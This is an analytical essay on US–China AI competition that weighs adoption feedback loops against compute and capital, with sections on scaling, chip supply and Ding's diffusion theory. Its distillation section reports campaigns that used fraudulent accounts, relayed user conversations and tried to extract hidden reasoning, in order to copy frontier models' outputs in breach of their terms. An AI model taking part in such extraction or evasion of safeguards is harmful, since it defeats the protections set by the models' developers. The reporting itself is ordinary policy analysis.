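Grok 4.5 is perhaps the best test so far of the argument that wide use leads to frontier models. A company with excellent usage data joined one with a huge supply of chips, and their model came close to the top without reaching it. It beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on several benchmarks in SpaceXAI's own chart, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) pointed out that the company did not claim Grok 4.5 beat the largest and newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Data and computation increased together, so nobody can credit the result to either alone.

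### Who receives the data

Cursor could do this because it ran the product itself. It saw every suggestion and every reaction, and could release a new version within hours. Speed matters because this kind of training works best on data from the current version of the model. Jackson and colleagues warn that older data make progress harder and raise the risk of training the model towards the wrong goal. Session logs from last year's model, or from another company's, are therefore less useful for this training.

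Open-weight models break this link between use and developer. When a firm downloads Kimi and runs it on its own servers, Moonshot sees none of the sessions. Cursor built Composer 2 from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, but the users' data belonged to an American company, which later used such data to train Grok. Cursor's next model, Composer 2.5, also started from Kimi K2.5, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes it as competitive with the leading American coding models at a fraction of the price. Moonshot could read Cursor's published account of the method, but it did not get the data, which went into an American model.

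Inside China, too, factories and hospitals that run open models on their own hardware give the labs no data unless they choose to share it. Firms that use a model on the developer's servers, including those that pay with government vouchers, produce logs the developer could learn from, as far as the law and their contracts allow. The AI Plus targets count both kinds of use. A lab could gain more from a million programmers on its own service than from many more people using copies that send it no data.

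Moonshot, a Chinese lab, released Kimi K3 with open weights on 16 July 2026. Within a day, the model had replaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched leaderboard for frontend coding (building the parts of a website that users see). It was the first Chinese model to lead that ranking, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). A lab that publishes its weights can therefore still reach the top of at least one test. The ranking does not show where the improvement came from, and Moonshot's own services, distillation and better training methods are all possible causes.

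### The American loop

American labs have far more users than Chinese labs, and they run most of their products themselves. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot and the most popular in China, had 155 million earlier in the year, according to figures cited in *别再问追没追上* (2026), a commentary published on the Chinese technology site Huxiu. Even if only a small share of conversations are useful for training, OpenAI has nearly eight times as many users to draw on.

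The difference in use between American and Chinese tools is larger in programming, where the evidence for learning from use is strongest. GitHub Copilot, an American coding assistant, had 304.1 million web visits in December 2025, while Baidu's Comate, the most visited Chinese one, had 1.85 million. Luong reports these figures and cites an estimate by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that American models received 93 percent of visits to leading chatbot sites worldwide in August 2025.

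Web visits leave out phone apps and AI features inside other products, so they probably understate use in China. The Chinese government says the country's daily use rose from 100 billion tokens in early 2024 to more than 30 trillion in late 2025, a 300-fold increase. Luong cautions that there is no comparable American figure. Growth that fast could eventually close the gap in use, but it is unclear from the total how many of the tokens came from difficult work that teaches a model something new.

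Huxiu uses the feedback argument to explain why China is behind. By its account, Chinese models come close to the best on short tasks and in Chinese, but they lose track of information in long jobs that involve many files and tools. It attributes part of the American lead to training on real workflows inside products and to data from users around the world. It expects Chinese labs to need one to two more years to catch up on long programming tasks. The commentary relies heavily on user reports from online forums, so its forecast is an informed guess. Its reasoning fits the Cursor results, though, and implies that a feedback loop can widen a lead as easily as close one.

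### A separate frontier for machines

Supporters of the physical loop can reply that all these comparisons concern software. Robots, vehicles and factory equipment may have a frontier of their own, where China's factories could matter more than OpenAI's users. Luong leans towards this view.

Jackson and colleagues note that a programming environment is much easier to simulate accurately than the settings in which robots work. A lab can create a million realistic coding tasks, but a simulated hand never grips a wet box exactly as a real one does. Data from real machines should therefore be more useful in robotics than in coding, and harder to replace with extra chips. According to Chan, the Chinese company Unitree says it built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. China's makers of electric cars, phones, batteries and sensors can supply many of the parts.

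So far, however, much of the robot data does not come from ordinary use. Chan describes specialised labs, set up with help from local governments, where human operators generate training data for robots. Carmakers such as Xiaomi and NIO are still experimenting with humanoids on their assembly lines. If factories already produced enough useful data through normal work, there would be less need for these labs. The labs may be needed only until robots are good enough to employ, but for now they are an investment in data that a country could make without wide adoption.

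Driving is a better test, since cars with driver-assistance software have been on the road for years. If the amount of deployment decided the outcome, Chinese companies should benefit, because China buys more new cars than any other country. But Chan reports that experts widely regard two American systems, Google's Waymo and Tesla's Full Self-Driving, as the global leaders. He also rates the robot models of Google DeepMind and the American start-up Physical Intelligence as the best, although he expects American firms to struggle to match China in making robots. Neither Chan nor Luong gives a before-and-after measurement, like Cursor's, of how much data from working robots or cars improved a model.

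Some Chinese scientists make a larger claim, that experience of the physical world will lead to general intelligence. The neuroscientist Mu-ming Poo argues that language models must interact with the physical world to develop an evolving "world model", an internal picture of how things behave. Researchers at Tsinghua University propose having a language model plan a robot's actions and learn from the results. If they are right, using robots in factories could eventually improve the same general models that write code and prove theorems.

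Existing robot projects mostly show language models improving robots, rather than the reverse. Shanghai AI Lab, for example, built its robot-control model InternVLA-M1 by adapting a small Qwen language model. The stronger claim would hold only if training on robot data made a language model better at tasks unrelated to robots, and Luong cites no experiment that has shown this.

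## The case that frontier models depend on compute and capital

The opposing view starts from the fact that neither of Luong's loops produces chips. A model's quality rises predictably with training compute, so frontier models come from the companies that can buy the most chips and keep the researchers who know how to use them. On this view, users matter mainly for the revenue they bring in.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, holds a similar view. In July 2026 he said China was six to eighteen months behind the US, mainly because of limited computing power, not a lack of talent (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*). Any lab head who wants more chips might say this, but the evidence on talent supports him. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026) puts the Chinese share of researchers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, at as much as half in 2022.

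A shortage of chips can also drive researchers away. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* that after new American restrictions in November 2026, a researcher at a leading Chinese technology firm said he and many colleagues were thinking of leaving model training.

### What scaling laws predict

Luong defines scaling laws as the empirical finding that performance improves predictably with more parameters, training compute and data. Researchers usually measure performance by the loss, which records how badly a model predicts the next token of text it has not seen. The loss tends to follow a power law:

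loss = floor + a × C^(−α)

Here C is training compute, the floor is the error that no amount of compute removes, and a and α are constants that a lab estimates from small runs. A lab can train a few small models, fit the curve and forecast the error of a run a hundred times larger. Investors in most other kinds of research can't predict as much of the result.

If α is 0.05, ten times the computation removes about 11 percent of the error above the floor, and halving that error takes about a million times the computation. Luong counts such diminishing returns against the American strategy. But they also explain why the leaders keep spending, since on a curve like this a lab can stay clearly ahead only by multiplying its budget again. The curve predicts only the loss, so it can't be used to tell when a model will start to write programs that work.

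Until recently, most of the computation went into pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI described GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, as its last model to rely mainly on scaling up that stage. The company had already found another use for computation, which was training reasoning models that work through a problem in writing before they answer. According to Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's scientists became confident that they could scale this training during a research project in mid-2023.

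That training relies on reinforcement learning, the method Cursor used on its coding models, and it needs problems whose answers a computer can check. Suppose a lab sets a million of them and the model attempts each one 100 times, writing 10,000 tokens per attempt. That comes to a trillion tokens, and the lab has to repeat the process with harder problems as the model improves. Luong puts Qwen3-Max's entire training data at 36 trillion tokens, so 36 such rounds would match it.

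Reinforcement learning weakens one premise of the case for adoption. Luong starts from a coming shortage of public text, but a lab with enough chips can now make much of its own training material. Users' work still helps by supplying realistic problems with checkable results. A lab without the chips to run millions of attempts cannot do much with those problems.

### The gap in chips and money

Luong's figures for 2025 are 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4 and 1.5 × 10^25 for Qwen3-Max. These totals are easier to grasp as chips and days. A reasonable rate for Nvidia's H100 in a large training run is 4 × 10^14 operations a second. Multiplying that rate by the number of chips gives the cluster's speed, and dividing a model's total by that speed gives its training time.

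| Chips in the cluster | Qwen3-Max | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 750 | 19 months | 53 years |
| 20,000 | 22 days | 2 years |
| 160,000 | 3 days | 90 days |

The smallest cluster is about the size at which a new American rule requires a licence for Chinese companies that use chips in foreign data centres, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). Real runs take longer than these because chips fail and engineers have to restart parts of the work. Labs also use a lot of computation on experiments before the final run. Gradient Flow's *China's AI Strengths Are Real. So Are the Structural Drags Behind Them* argues that chip shortages do much of their damage by slowing this cycle of trial and correction, which produces many improvements.

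The gap between American and Chinese spending has widened since 2025, when Bloomberg Intelligence's estimates implied a ratio of roughly nine to one. For 2026, it expected Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google to spend more than $400 billion and Chinese spending not to grow. By April, the four companies planned to spend $650 billion, Chan told Congress. If Chinese spending stayed flat, the ratio would be about sixteen to one. Using Bank of America's higher figure for China, it would be about seven to one. These budgets pay for serving users as well as for training.

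There is a similar gap between individual companies. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft's capital spending on AI was about $80 billion in 2025 alone. China's new $138 billion national venture fund has to cover many industries besides language models, including robotics. Even if all of it went to AI data centres, it would equal only about a fifth of what the four American companies planned to spend in a single year.

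### Can users pay for the frontier?

The best evidence that wide use can pay for a great deal of training comes from the United States. In August 2026 SemiAnalysis put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion and credited its growth to coding and similar tasks.

Even so, $65 billion is a tenth of what the four largest American spenders planned for the year. Those four fund their data centres largely from advertising, online shopping, software and ordinary cloud services. Alibaba also has a large shopping business to draw on. In both countries, much of the capital comes from companies that were already rich before chatbots. AI adoption has added to their budgets but is not the main source.

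Independent Chinese labs have much less money. MiniMax, one of the best known, raised $619 million when it listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange, an amount equal to about three and a half days of Anthropic's revenue.

Token counts give a rough ceiling on Chinese labs' revenue. China used roughly 30 trillion tokens a day in late 2025. If developers had sold all of them at the January 2026 price of Kimi K2.5, $1.20 per million, they would have taken in $36 million a day, or about $13 billion a year. At GPT-5.2's price of $4.81 per million, they would have taken in about $53 billion a year. Actual revenue must have been far lower, because many people use free chatbots and many firms run models themselves. Even if use had tripled by August 2026, the ceiling at Kimi's price would have been only $39 billion a year, well below Anthropic's revenue alone.

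Low prices cause much of this difference. Chinese labs compete for customers who are reluctant to pay for software, and most of the labs publish their models' weights. Any cloud company can then host those models, so a developer that raises its price loses customers to other hosts. Fireworks, an American company that hosts open models, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day by SemiAnalysis's count, more than all of China did in late 2025. When customers use a Chinese model through Fireworks, the model's developer gains popularity, but Fireworks makes the sale.

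A price war also means each chip must do more work to cover its cost. Nvidia's B300 chip rented for $7.19 an hour in late November 2026, according to an index cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That is about $173 a day. To cover the rent, a lab that charges Kimi's price has to serve about 1,660 tokens a second on each chip, day and night, while a lab that charges GPT-5.2's price needs to serve about 415. Efficient models can reach the higher rate, but a lab that only just reaches it has no money left for training.

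The price war could hurt the leaders too. SemiAnalysis describes a widespread fear that cheap open models will make AI a commodity and destroy frontier labs' profits. If that happened, American companies would have less income to invest in the next generation, and a follower might gain ground without earning more itself. SemiAnalysis considers the fear exaggerated.

### Chips that serve users cannot train models

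AI Plus faces a further difficulty if it succeeds. Each chip that answers a user's question is unavailable for training at that moment. If a country has N chips, its users need U tokens a day and each chip can serve e tokens a day, then

chips left for training = N − U/e

If a chip serves 1,000 tokens a second, serving 30 trillion tokens a day takes about 350,000 chips running around the clock, more than twice the 160,000 that would train a Grok 4 in 90 days. At 5,000 tokens a second, it takes about 70,000. The range is wide because serving rates depend on the chip, the model and the length of the questions, and labs rarely disclose how they divide their hardware.

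An American lab can treat the division of chips between serving users and training models as a budgeting problem. If users pay more than the chips cost, the lab orders more, and wide use enlarges its training clusters over time. A Chinese lab with the same income may be unable to buy more advanced chips, so serving and training compete for a fixed stock. Adoption crowds out training only when chips are rationed in this way, and a government that pushes AI into every office under those conditions makes the shortage worse.

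Labs can reduce the competition for chips between serving users and training. They can serve users on older or domestic chips and save the best ones for training, or train at night when fewer people ask questions. In quiet hours, serving chips can also generate the attempts that reinforcement learning needs, since these are ordinary model output. Publishing the weights moves the work of serving to users' own machines, which frees the lab's chips but still uses the country's. The lab also gives up the revenue and session data.

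### Whether demand will produce the missing chips

Supporters of the adoption strategy answer that wide use will create a domestic chip industry large enough to end the rationing. A hospital that runs its models on Huawei's chips gives Huawei revenue, volume and reports of problems.

China's chipmakers have grown considerably. Chan cites estimates from the research firm IDC that domestic chips made up nearly 41 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025, about half of them from Huawei. He expects Huawei to make 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, while Cambricon plans to make 500,000 chips of its own. The new Ascend also works better with programs written for Nvidia's software, which makes it easier to switch from Nvidia. Chinese labs help the chipmakers improve this fit between hardware and software, which is the clearest way that users make the product better.

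More orders would do less to increase the number of chips. Huawei already has a protected market, because Beijing has blocked Nvidia imports and pressed companies to buy domestic products, and Nvidia announced on 17 November that it would halt sales to China, according to Parekh. Chan places the bottleneck in the factories, so more orders would lengthen the wait for chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that print the finest circuit patterns in one pass, and it cannot sell them to China. Chinese plants print the patterns in several passes on older equipment, which ruins more chips and raises the cost of the rest.

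Parekh reports that Nvidia's chips will deliver more than 25 times as much AI computation this year as Huawei's. Chinese manufacturers aim to raise advanced chip production fivefold within one to two years. If Huawei's computing output grew in line with that goal while Nvidia's doubled each year, Huawei would catch up in about three and a half years with a fivefold rise every year, or in nearly 29 years with a fivefold rise every two years. Neither rate would last that long, but the time needed to catch up depends heavily on how fast the factories expand.

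Huawei partly makes up for weaker chips by linking many of them into one system, such as its CloudMatrix 384. These systems use more electricity for the same work, but that matters less in China than in most countries. China added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025. Chan concludes that export controls can slow Chinese AI in the near term but are unlikely to stop it in the long run.

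### Why the lag is months and not years

China is less far behind than it would be if training compute decided everything. If compute grew at the rate *Sovereign by necessity?* gives for the cost of the leading edge, a 33-fold gap would equal about three to five years of growth. Even if compute grew fivefold a year, the gap would equal more than two years, but the longest lag Liang mentioned was eighteen months.

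The scaling curve is part of the explanation. With α at 0.05, training with 33 times the computation removes only about 16 percent of the error above the floor. Chinese labs have also become very good at getting more from the compute they have. Moonshot's Kimi K2 models have about a trillion parameters but use only 32 billion for each token, roughly 3 percent. Standard models compare each token with every earlier one, so a document twice as long takes about four times as much computation. DeepSeek and Moonshot have both designed ways to avoid most of those comparisons. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 on 23 November 2026 and says that a new design lets the model, which has 750 billion parameters, match models with two to three trillion.

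American labs can adopt these methods too, which would leave the ratio at 33 to 1. They also keep their own training methods as trade secrets. Hsiao (2026) notes in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers now build products directly on Chinese models.

Followers gain more from knowing what works. SemiAnalysis divides the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agentic. At the start of each, a frontier lab made a discovery and jumped ahead, then others worked out what it had done and copied it. Open models caught up with each era's first closed model in half the time they had taken in the era before. A lab that already knows long written reasoning improves answers can skip the dozens of ideas that failed. But followers need someone else to make the discovery first, and compute lets the leaders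 try more ideas.

### What distillation can do

Distillation, which trains a model on answers from the leader's model, saves computation in the same way. Suppose a weaker model solves a hard problem once in 200 attempts. It has to generate all 200 to get one correct solution to train on. A stronger model may give a good worked solution on the first request, and the weaker model can train on that instead. A former Alibaba engineer quoted in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) described the attraction as getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

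Distillation can require little training data. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model and built 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. They also warned that relying heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on breakthroughs by others.

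American companies say that Chinese labs now distill their models on an industrial scale, in breach of terms that forbid using the models to train competitors. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of obtaining more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It also said that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new model within 24 hours of the model's release.

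By September Anthropic had also reported campaigns by seven Chinese labs. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes the largest to Alibaba. It involved over 151 million exchanges between May and July, which Anthropic says were used in three generations of Qwen. At 2,000 tokens each, the exchanges would total about 300 billion tokens, less than 1 percent of Qwen3-Max's training data. Anthropic's own experiments found that fewer exchanges can produce large gains in coding, reasoning and the use of software tools.

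OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes similar attempts, starting in early July 2026, to extract the hidden reasoning of its models. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the company blamed Moonshot. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November, describes the practice as both a safety problem and a commercial one. Google published a threat tracker on the subject earlier in the year, and Chan says that Google DeepMind has documented campaigns like those Anthropic found. All three companies would benefit from tighter rules on their Chinese competitors. Chinese officials defend distillation as a standard technique.

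One of Anthropic's findings connects distillation to adoption. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot sent conversations between their own models and users to Claude, then trained on Claude's replies. Many of the conversations came through third-party services, common in the United States and Europe, that pass requests on to different models. The users' realistic questions were more useful for training because a stronger American model was available to answer them. A lab at the frontier would not have that help.

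Distillation also becomes less useful as the student model approaches its teacher, because the teacher's answers stop being better than its own. Further progress then requires more expensive methods. Developers can distill only models they can access, and Anthropic found no distillation attempts on its Mythos models, which are not available to the general public. Training on the copied answers also takes chips, so Anthropic argues that export controls limit distillation too.

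Sources disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. An American official told Reuters that it is the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, along with engineering, algorithms and data. Chan agrees with the second view and points to original Chinese research that American scientists recognise. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from an American technology policy group, acknowledges that benchmark scores cannot separate a lab's own advances from copied ones. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, suggest dividing Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part that depends on the United States, for example through smuggled chips and distillation. If that supply stopped, the size of the second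 part would become clear.

### November 2026

Something like that test is now under way. The two American labs began policing distillation much more strictly in September, and the licensing rule for chips in foreign data centres took effect on 19 November. According to Parekh, Moonshot had obtained the vast majority of its Nvidia computing power abroad, including much of what it used to train Kimi K3.

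The first effects were delays. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation had helped delay it and that the chip rule could push the launch into 2027. Moonshot cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia. It expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all foreign computing power. Researchers at DeepSeek estimated in October that their lag of three to six months could grow to nine months if distillation stopped completely.

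Distillation has not stopped completely. DeepSeek and Moonshot distilled OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra after its release in September, according to The Information's *OpenAI's Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China's AI Labs*. As OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their defences, many Chinese firms turned to Google's models, according to The Information's *Google's Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*. Existing foreign data centres also have until about mid-February 2027 to obtain licences, so some labs may keep their rented chips until then. If the lag widens next year, analysts will struggle to tell how much of the change came from losing chips and how much from losing access to US models' outputs, because the two restrictions arrived within weeks of each other.

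## The case that spreading AI matters more than leading it

If Chinese labs do fall nine months behind, the harm to China depends on how much being first matters. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks it usually matters less than governments assume. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Princeton University Press, 2024), Ding argues that the countries that gained most from technological revolutions were those that spread a new technology through their whole economy, even when others had done as much to invent it.

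Ding's theory is the main scholarly support for the view that trailing the frontier matters little. It does not predict that the best user of a technology will later become its best maker. But his historical cases also show which countries went on to lead in research, so they are evidence both on whether trailing matters and on whether adoption leads to the frontier.

### Leading sectors and general-purpose technologies

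Ding argues against leading-sector theory, which holds that a breakthrough creates a few fast-growing industries, and that the country that dominates them collects monopoly profits until others learn to compete. Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, a review of Ding's book, quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner's summary, in which great powers rose through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". Under this theory, the country whose labs have the best AI models has the advantage.

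Ding starts instead from general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, have uses in nearly every sector, and become more valuable as people invent other things to go with them. All this takes time. Wellisz (2024) uses the example of electricity in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review for the International Monetary Fund's magazine. Many early electric factories replaced the steam engine with one large motor that turned the same shafts and belts. The large gains came later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the work. According to the economist Paul David, electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and took about two more decades to reach half.

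Rebuilding thousands of factories takes many ordinary engineers. Ding therefore puts more weight on education and training that widen the pool of people with the relevant skills than on institutions that produce a few brilliant scientists. In *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?* (2025), he told the podcaster Kaiser Kuo that leadership depends on the links between a country's technology hubs, such as Silicon Valley, and smaller cities such as Iowa City, where Ding grew up.

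*The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (Ding 2021), the Oxford thesis on which the book builds, compares the two theories' differing predictions.

| | Leading sectors | General-purpose technologies |
|---|---|---|
| When the gains arrive | Soon after the breakthrough | After a long period of spread |
| Where a country gets ahead | Innovation, through monopoly profits | Diffusion |
| Where growth occurs | A few new industries, with some spillover | Many sectors at once |
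| Skills in shortest supply | Top researchers in the new industries | Average engineers who can apply the technology |

### Three industrial revolutions

Cotton textiles are usually considered the leading sector in Britain's growth. Ding compares cotton with iron, the steam engine and the factory system, and finds that growth surged after a delay, as iron machinery spread through many industries. Britain had an advantage in mechanics who could build and repair such machines. Some of them learned at mechanics' institutes, which held evening lectures.

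Britain had also invented much of this machinery, so the effect of inventing it is hard to separate from the effect of spreading it. On a 2025 podcast from the Brussels think tank ECIPE, Ding said the book is about how technology helped Britain to lead, if it did, and is not meant to explain the whole of Britain's rise.

The second case better separates spreading a technology from leading in it. In the late nineteenth century, Germany had the most celebrated chemical industry and scientists, while American manufacturers excelled at making interchangeable parts with machine tools. Both countries gained on Britain, but the United States took the lead in productivity across the economy. In *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews of the book in the journal *Asia Policy*, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen add that American firms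 applied basic chemical processes across many industries even though Germany led in chemistry. America also had a huge domestic market, cheap land and abundant raw materials, and comparing only two countries cannot show how much each factor contributed.

Japan never overtook the United States, although leading-sector theory implied that it would. Its leading sectors grew faster than the American ones between 1960 and 1990, and its firms dominated consumer electronics. But its catch-up in income and productivity stalled in the 1990s, when computers were spreading more widely through the American economy, including services. American universities had also trained a broader base of computer engineers.

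David Kang, another reviewer, doubts that computers explain much of this. Japan had far fewer people than the United States, so it would have needed a much higher income per person to match the American economy. Kang also blames Japan's reluctance to reform. Its economy grew 0.97 percent a year from 1990 to 2019. At 3 percent, it would have reached about $11 trillion in 2019 instead of $6.2 trillion.

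Ding replies that great-power strength depends on efficiency as well as size. One common measure multiplies total output by output per person. In the early 1990s Japan peaked at about 71 percent of American output and 85 percent of American output per person, for a score of about 0.60 if the United States scores 1. China now has about 65 percent of American output and four times the population, so it scores about 0.11. By this measure Japan was a much stronger challenger than China is today.

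For frontier AI, though, Kang's emphasis on total size is more useful. A training cluster costs about the same in a rich country as in a poor one, so a lab's budget depends more on the total money available than on income per person. Ding's measure may be right for military power but still understate China's ability to pay for large models.

In the book's statistical test, which goes beyond the great powers, Ding compares many countries to see whether those with a broader base of software-engineering skills also adopted computers more widely. Wei and Solingen treat this as evidence that the theory generalises. But the test covers only the step from skills to spread. The step from spread to economic leadership still rests on three cases, and the test does not measure whether wide use of computers made a country better at inventing them.

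### Whether American research followed American adoption

The United States spread electrical and machine technology before it led the underlying science. Michael Faraday and James Clerk Maxwell in Britain and Heinrich Hertz in Germany did much of the founding work on electromagnetism. By 1914, scientists working in the United States had won three Nobel Prizes in the sciences, compared with more than a dozen for those working in Germany. By then, American income per person had passed Britain's.

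Engineering is different. Thomas Edison opened a commercial power station in New York in 1882, and American companies were soon among the best makers of electrical equipment in the world. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg, whose work Ding draws on, showed how this could happen in machine tools. American toolmakers solved a problem for gunmakers, then sold the improved tool to makers of sewing machines, and later to bicycle and car factories. Each industry brought new problems, and the toolmakers carried the solutions to the next.

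A frontier model is more like a machine tool than a theory in physics, so Rosenberg's account is the best historical support for the idea that adoption leads to frontier models. Adoption improved machine tools because toolmakers dealt directly with their customers. Cursor has the same advantage with programmers, but Moonshot lacks it when a factory downloads a Kimi model and runs it independently.

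American leadership in science came later and had several causes. One was revenue from widely used technology. General Electric opened a research laboratory in 1900 and AT&T created Bell Labs in 1925, and both companies paid for research by selling services and equipment that millions of Americans used. Each laboratory had produced a Nobel Prize by 1937. Two other causes had nothing to do with American factories. Scientists such as Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi fled fascism in Europe and came to the United States, and the Second World War led the government to fund research on a new scale. By the mid-1960s the federal government was funding about two thirds of all American research and development.

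Diffusion made the United States rich enough to afford that spending, but the government still had to decide to spend. The country took a clear lead in science after 1945, about sixty years after Edison's power station opened. China's target date of 2030 is only about four years away.

The wealth that comes from adoption also builds slowly compared with the gap in AI budgets. If wide use of AI added a percentage point to China's growth every year for 20 years, the economy would end up 22 percent larger than otherwise (1.01^20 ≈ 1.22), and an AI budget that kept its share of the economy would also be 22 percent larger. American companies outspent Chinese ones by about nine to one in 2025. To close that gap, China would have to devote a much larger share of its economy to AI, which it could do with or without wide adoption.

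### China's diffusion deficit

Ding thinks it is nearly backwards to describe the United States as the country that invents and China as the one that applies inventions quickly and at scale, as people often do. In testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Ding (2023) argued that most assessments of China look at patents, papers and research budgets and neglect how well the country puts technology to use. *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (Ding, 2024) makes the same case at greater length.

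A country has a diffusion deficit when its ability to spread technology trails far behind its ability to innovate. *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024), an essay for FPRI, cites as evidence that Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt digital factories, industrial robots, smart sensors and important industrial software. The fast spread of a consumer product such as mobile payments does not contradict this, because a payment app changes a single activity while industrial software can change how a whole factory works.

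The essay compares China with the Soviet Union of the 1960s, which was also better at innovating than at spreading new technology. This comparison is a problem for the view that adoption leads to the frontier. The Soviet Union still put the first satellite and the first person into space, so a state that concentrated money and talent on one field could reach the frontier there without wide adoption, at least for a time.

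If Ding is right, AI Plus is an attempt to fix a weakness. Early data on AI fit this reading. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) found that AI wrote about 30 percent of American developers' new Python functions at the end of 2024, compared with 12 to 24 percent in China and four other countries. But Johannes Wachs, an economist who worked on that research, said in Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one third of new software code* that the gap might close quickly after DeepSeek's breakthroughs. Ding's evidence on the deficit predates AI Plus, so it cannot show whether the programme is working.

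### What the other reviewers doubted

Drezner finds the historical argument persuasive but sees little use for it in policy, because nobody can act on the theory without knowing in advance which technologies will prove to be general-purpose. If green energy spread more widely than AI, for example, a country might need different institutions. Ding concedes that prediction is hard and points to partial methods. One counts the technical classes covered by patents that use a technology's vocabulary, since a technology that turns up in many classes is probably useful in many industries.

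Drezner also objects that the delay makes the theory hard to use. If power shifts because of choices made decades earlier, few politicians will see the results of their decisions or get credit for them. Ding answers that some American programmes to train chip workers are long-term investments of this kind, and that leaders can at least learn from research what to avoid, such as turning away Chinese students, who add to America's supply of AI engineers.

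Ding considers the United States well placed to win the race to spread AI, and says its policymakers are too preoccupied with stopping leaks of advanced technology. Export controls on chips complicate that criticism, because they slow both the training and the adoption of AI in China.

Drezner also complains that the book says little about politics. Ding replies that diffusion benefits a large, scattered group, while support for a leading industry benefits a few firms that know exactly what they stand to gain. A chipmaker that expects a subsidy worth billions will lobby harder than a hundred thousand small manufacturers that might each save a little. This may help explain why the most urgent language in China's Five-Year Plan concerns chips, although there is also a strong strategic case for them. Ding suggests that decentralised systems may be better at training people for a new technology,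 but leaves that for others to test.

Victor Seow, a historian of technology, asks what counts as successful uptake and who measures it. This matters for AI Plus because its 90 percent target is loosely defined. A factory that buys an agent to satisfy a local official and then ignores it could count towards the target. Ding's theory depends on a slower kind of adoption, in which factories reorganise their work, and the percentage of users may not show whether that has happened.

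Wei and Solingen raise the problem of dependence on foreign platforms. A country that spreads a technology it cannot make relies on whoever supplies it. Ding told Kuo that the most advanced economies in his historical cases were all competing over the basic breakthroughs, so this risk was small for them. His theory therefore compares countries that were already near the frontier. It gives China, which has strong open models of its own, more reason to accept a lag than it gives a country with no capable developers.

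### Whether AI rewards being first

Wei and Solingen also ask whether AI is a special case, because it can replace workers and might drive its own spread. A more extreme version of this idea is the main challenge to Ding's theory. If AI systems take over most of the work of building better AI systems, each generation could produce the next one faster. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) describes a widespread belief among people who work on AI and AI safety that this will happen within a few years, and that the resulting systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive, whereas electricity took decades.

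Suppose the leading lab is six months ahead when AI starts to do its research, and its progress becomes ten times as fast. When the follower reaches the same point six months later, the leader's models will be ahead by five years of progress at the old pace, up from six months. If the follower then speeds up equally, it will still be six months behind on the calendar. A follower with fewer chips would probably speed up less, since automated researchers also need computing power for their experiments, and then the calendar lag would grow too.

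Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give the most direct answer in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They consider AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that its effects on society will come only as fast as people and organisations change. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years unless regulators and companies found better ways to run them. Narayanan and Kapoor made an earlier version of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which treats even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

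The evidence so far supports the economic argument that spreading AI matters more than leading it. More than a billion people started using chatbots within four years of ChatGPT's release, far faster than factories took up electric motors. Work has been reorganised much more slowly than use has spread, and slow reorganisation is also what delayed the gains from electricity.

Research is a harder test for their view. Kapoor and colleagues take the automation of AI research seriously, and see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first experiments, expert reviewers rejected the papers written by the strongest AI agents. But much AI research has checkable answers. A lab can measure whether a new method lowers a model's loss or lets a chip serve more tokens, and agents that only improved such numbers could still speed up progress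 considerably.

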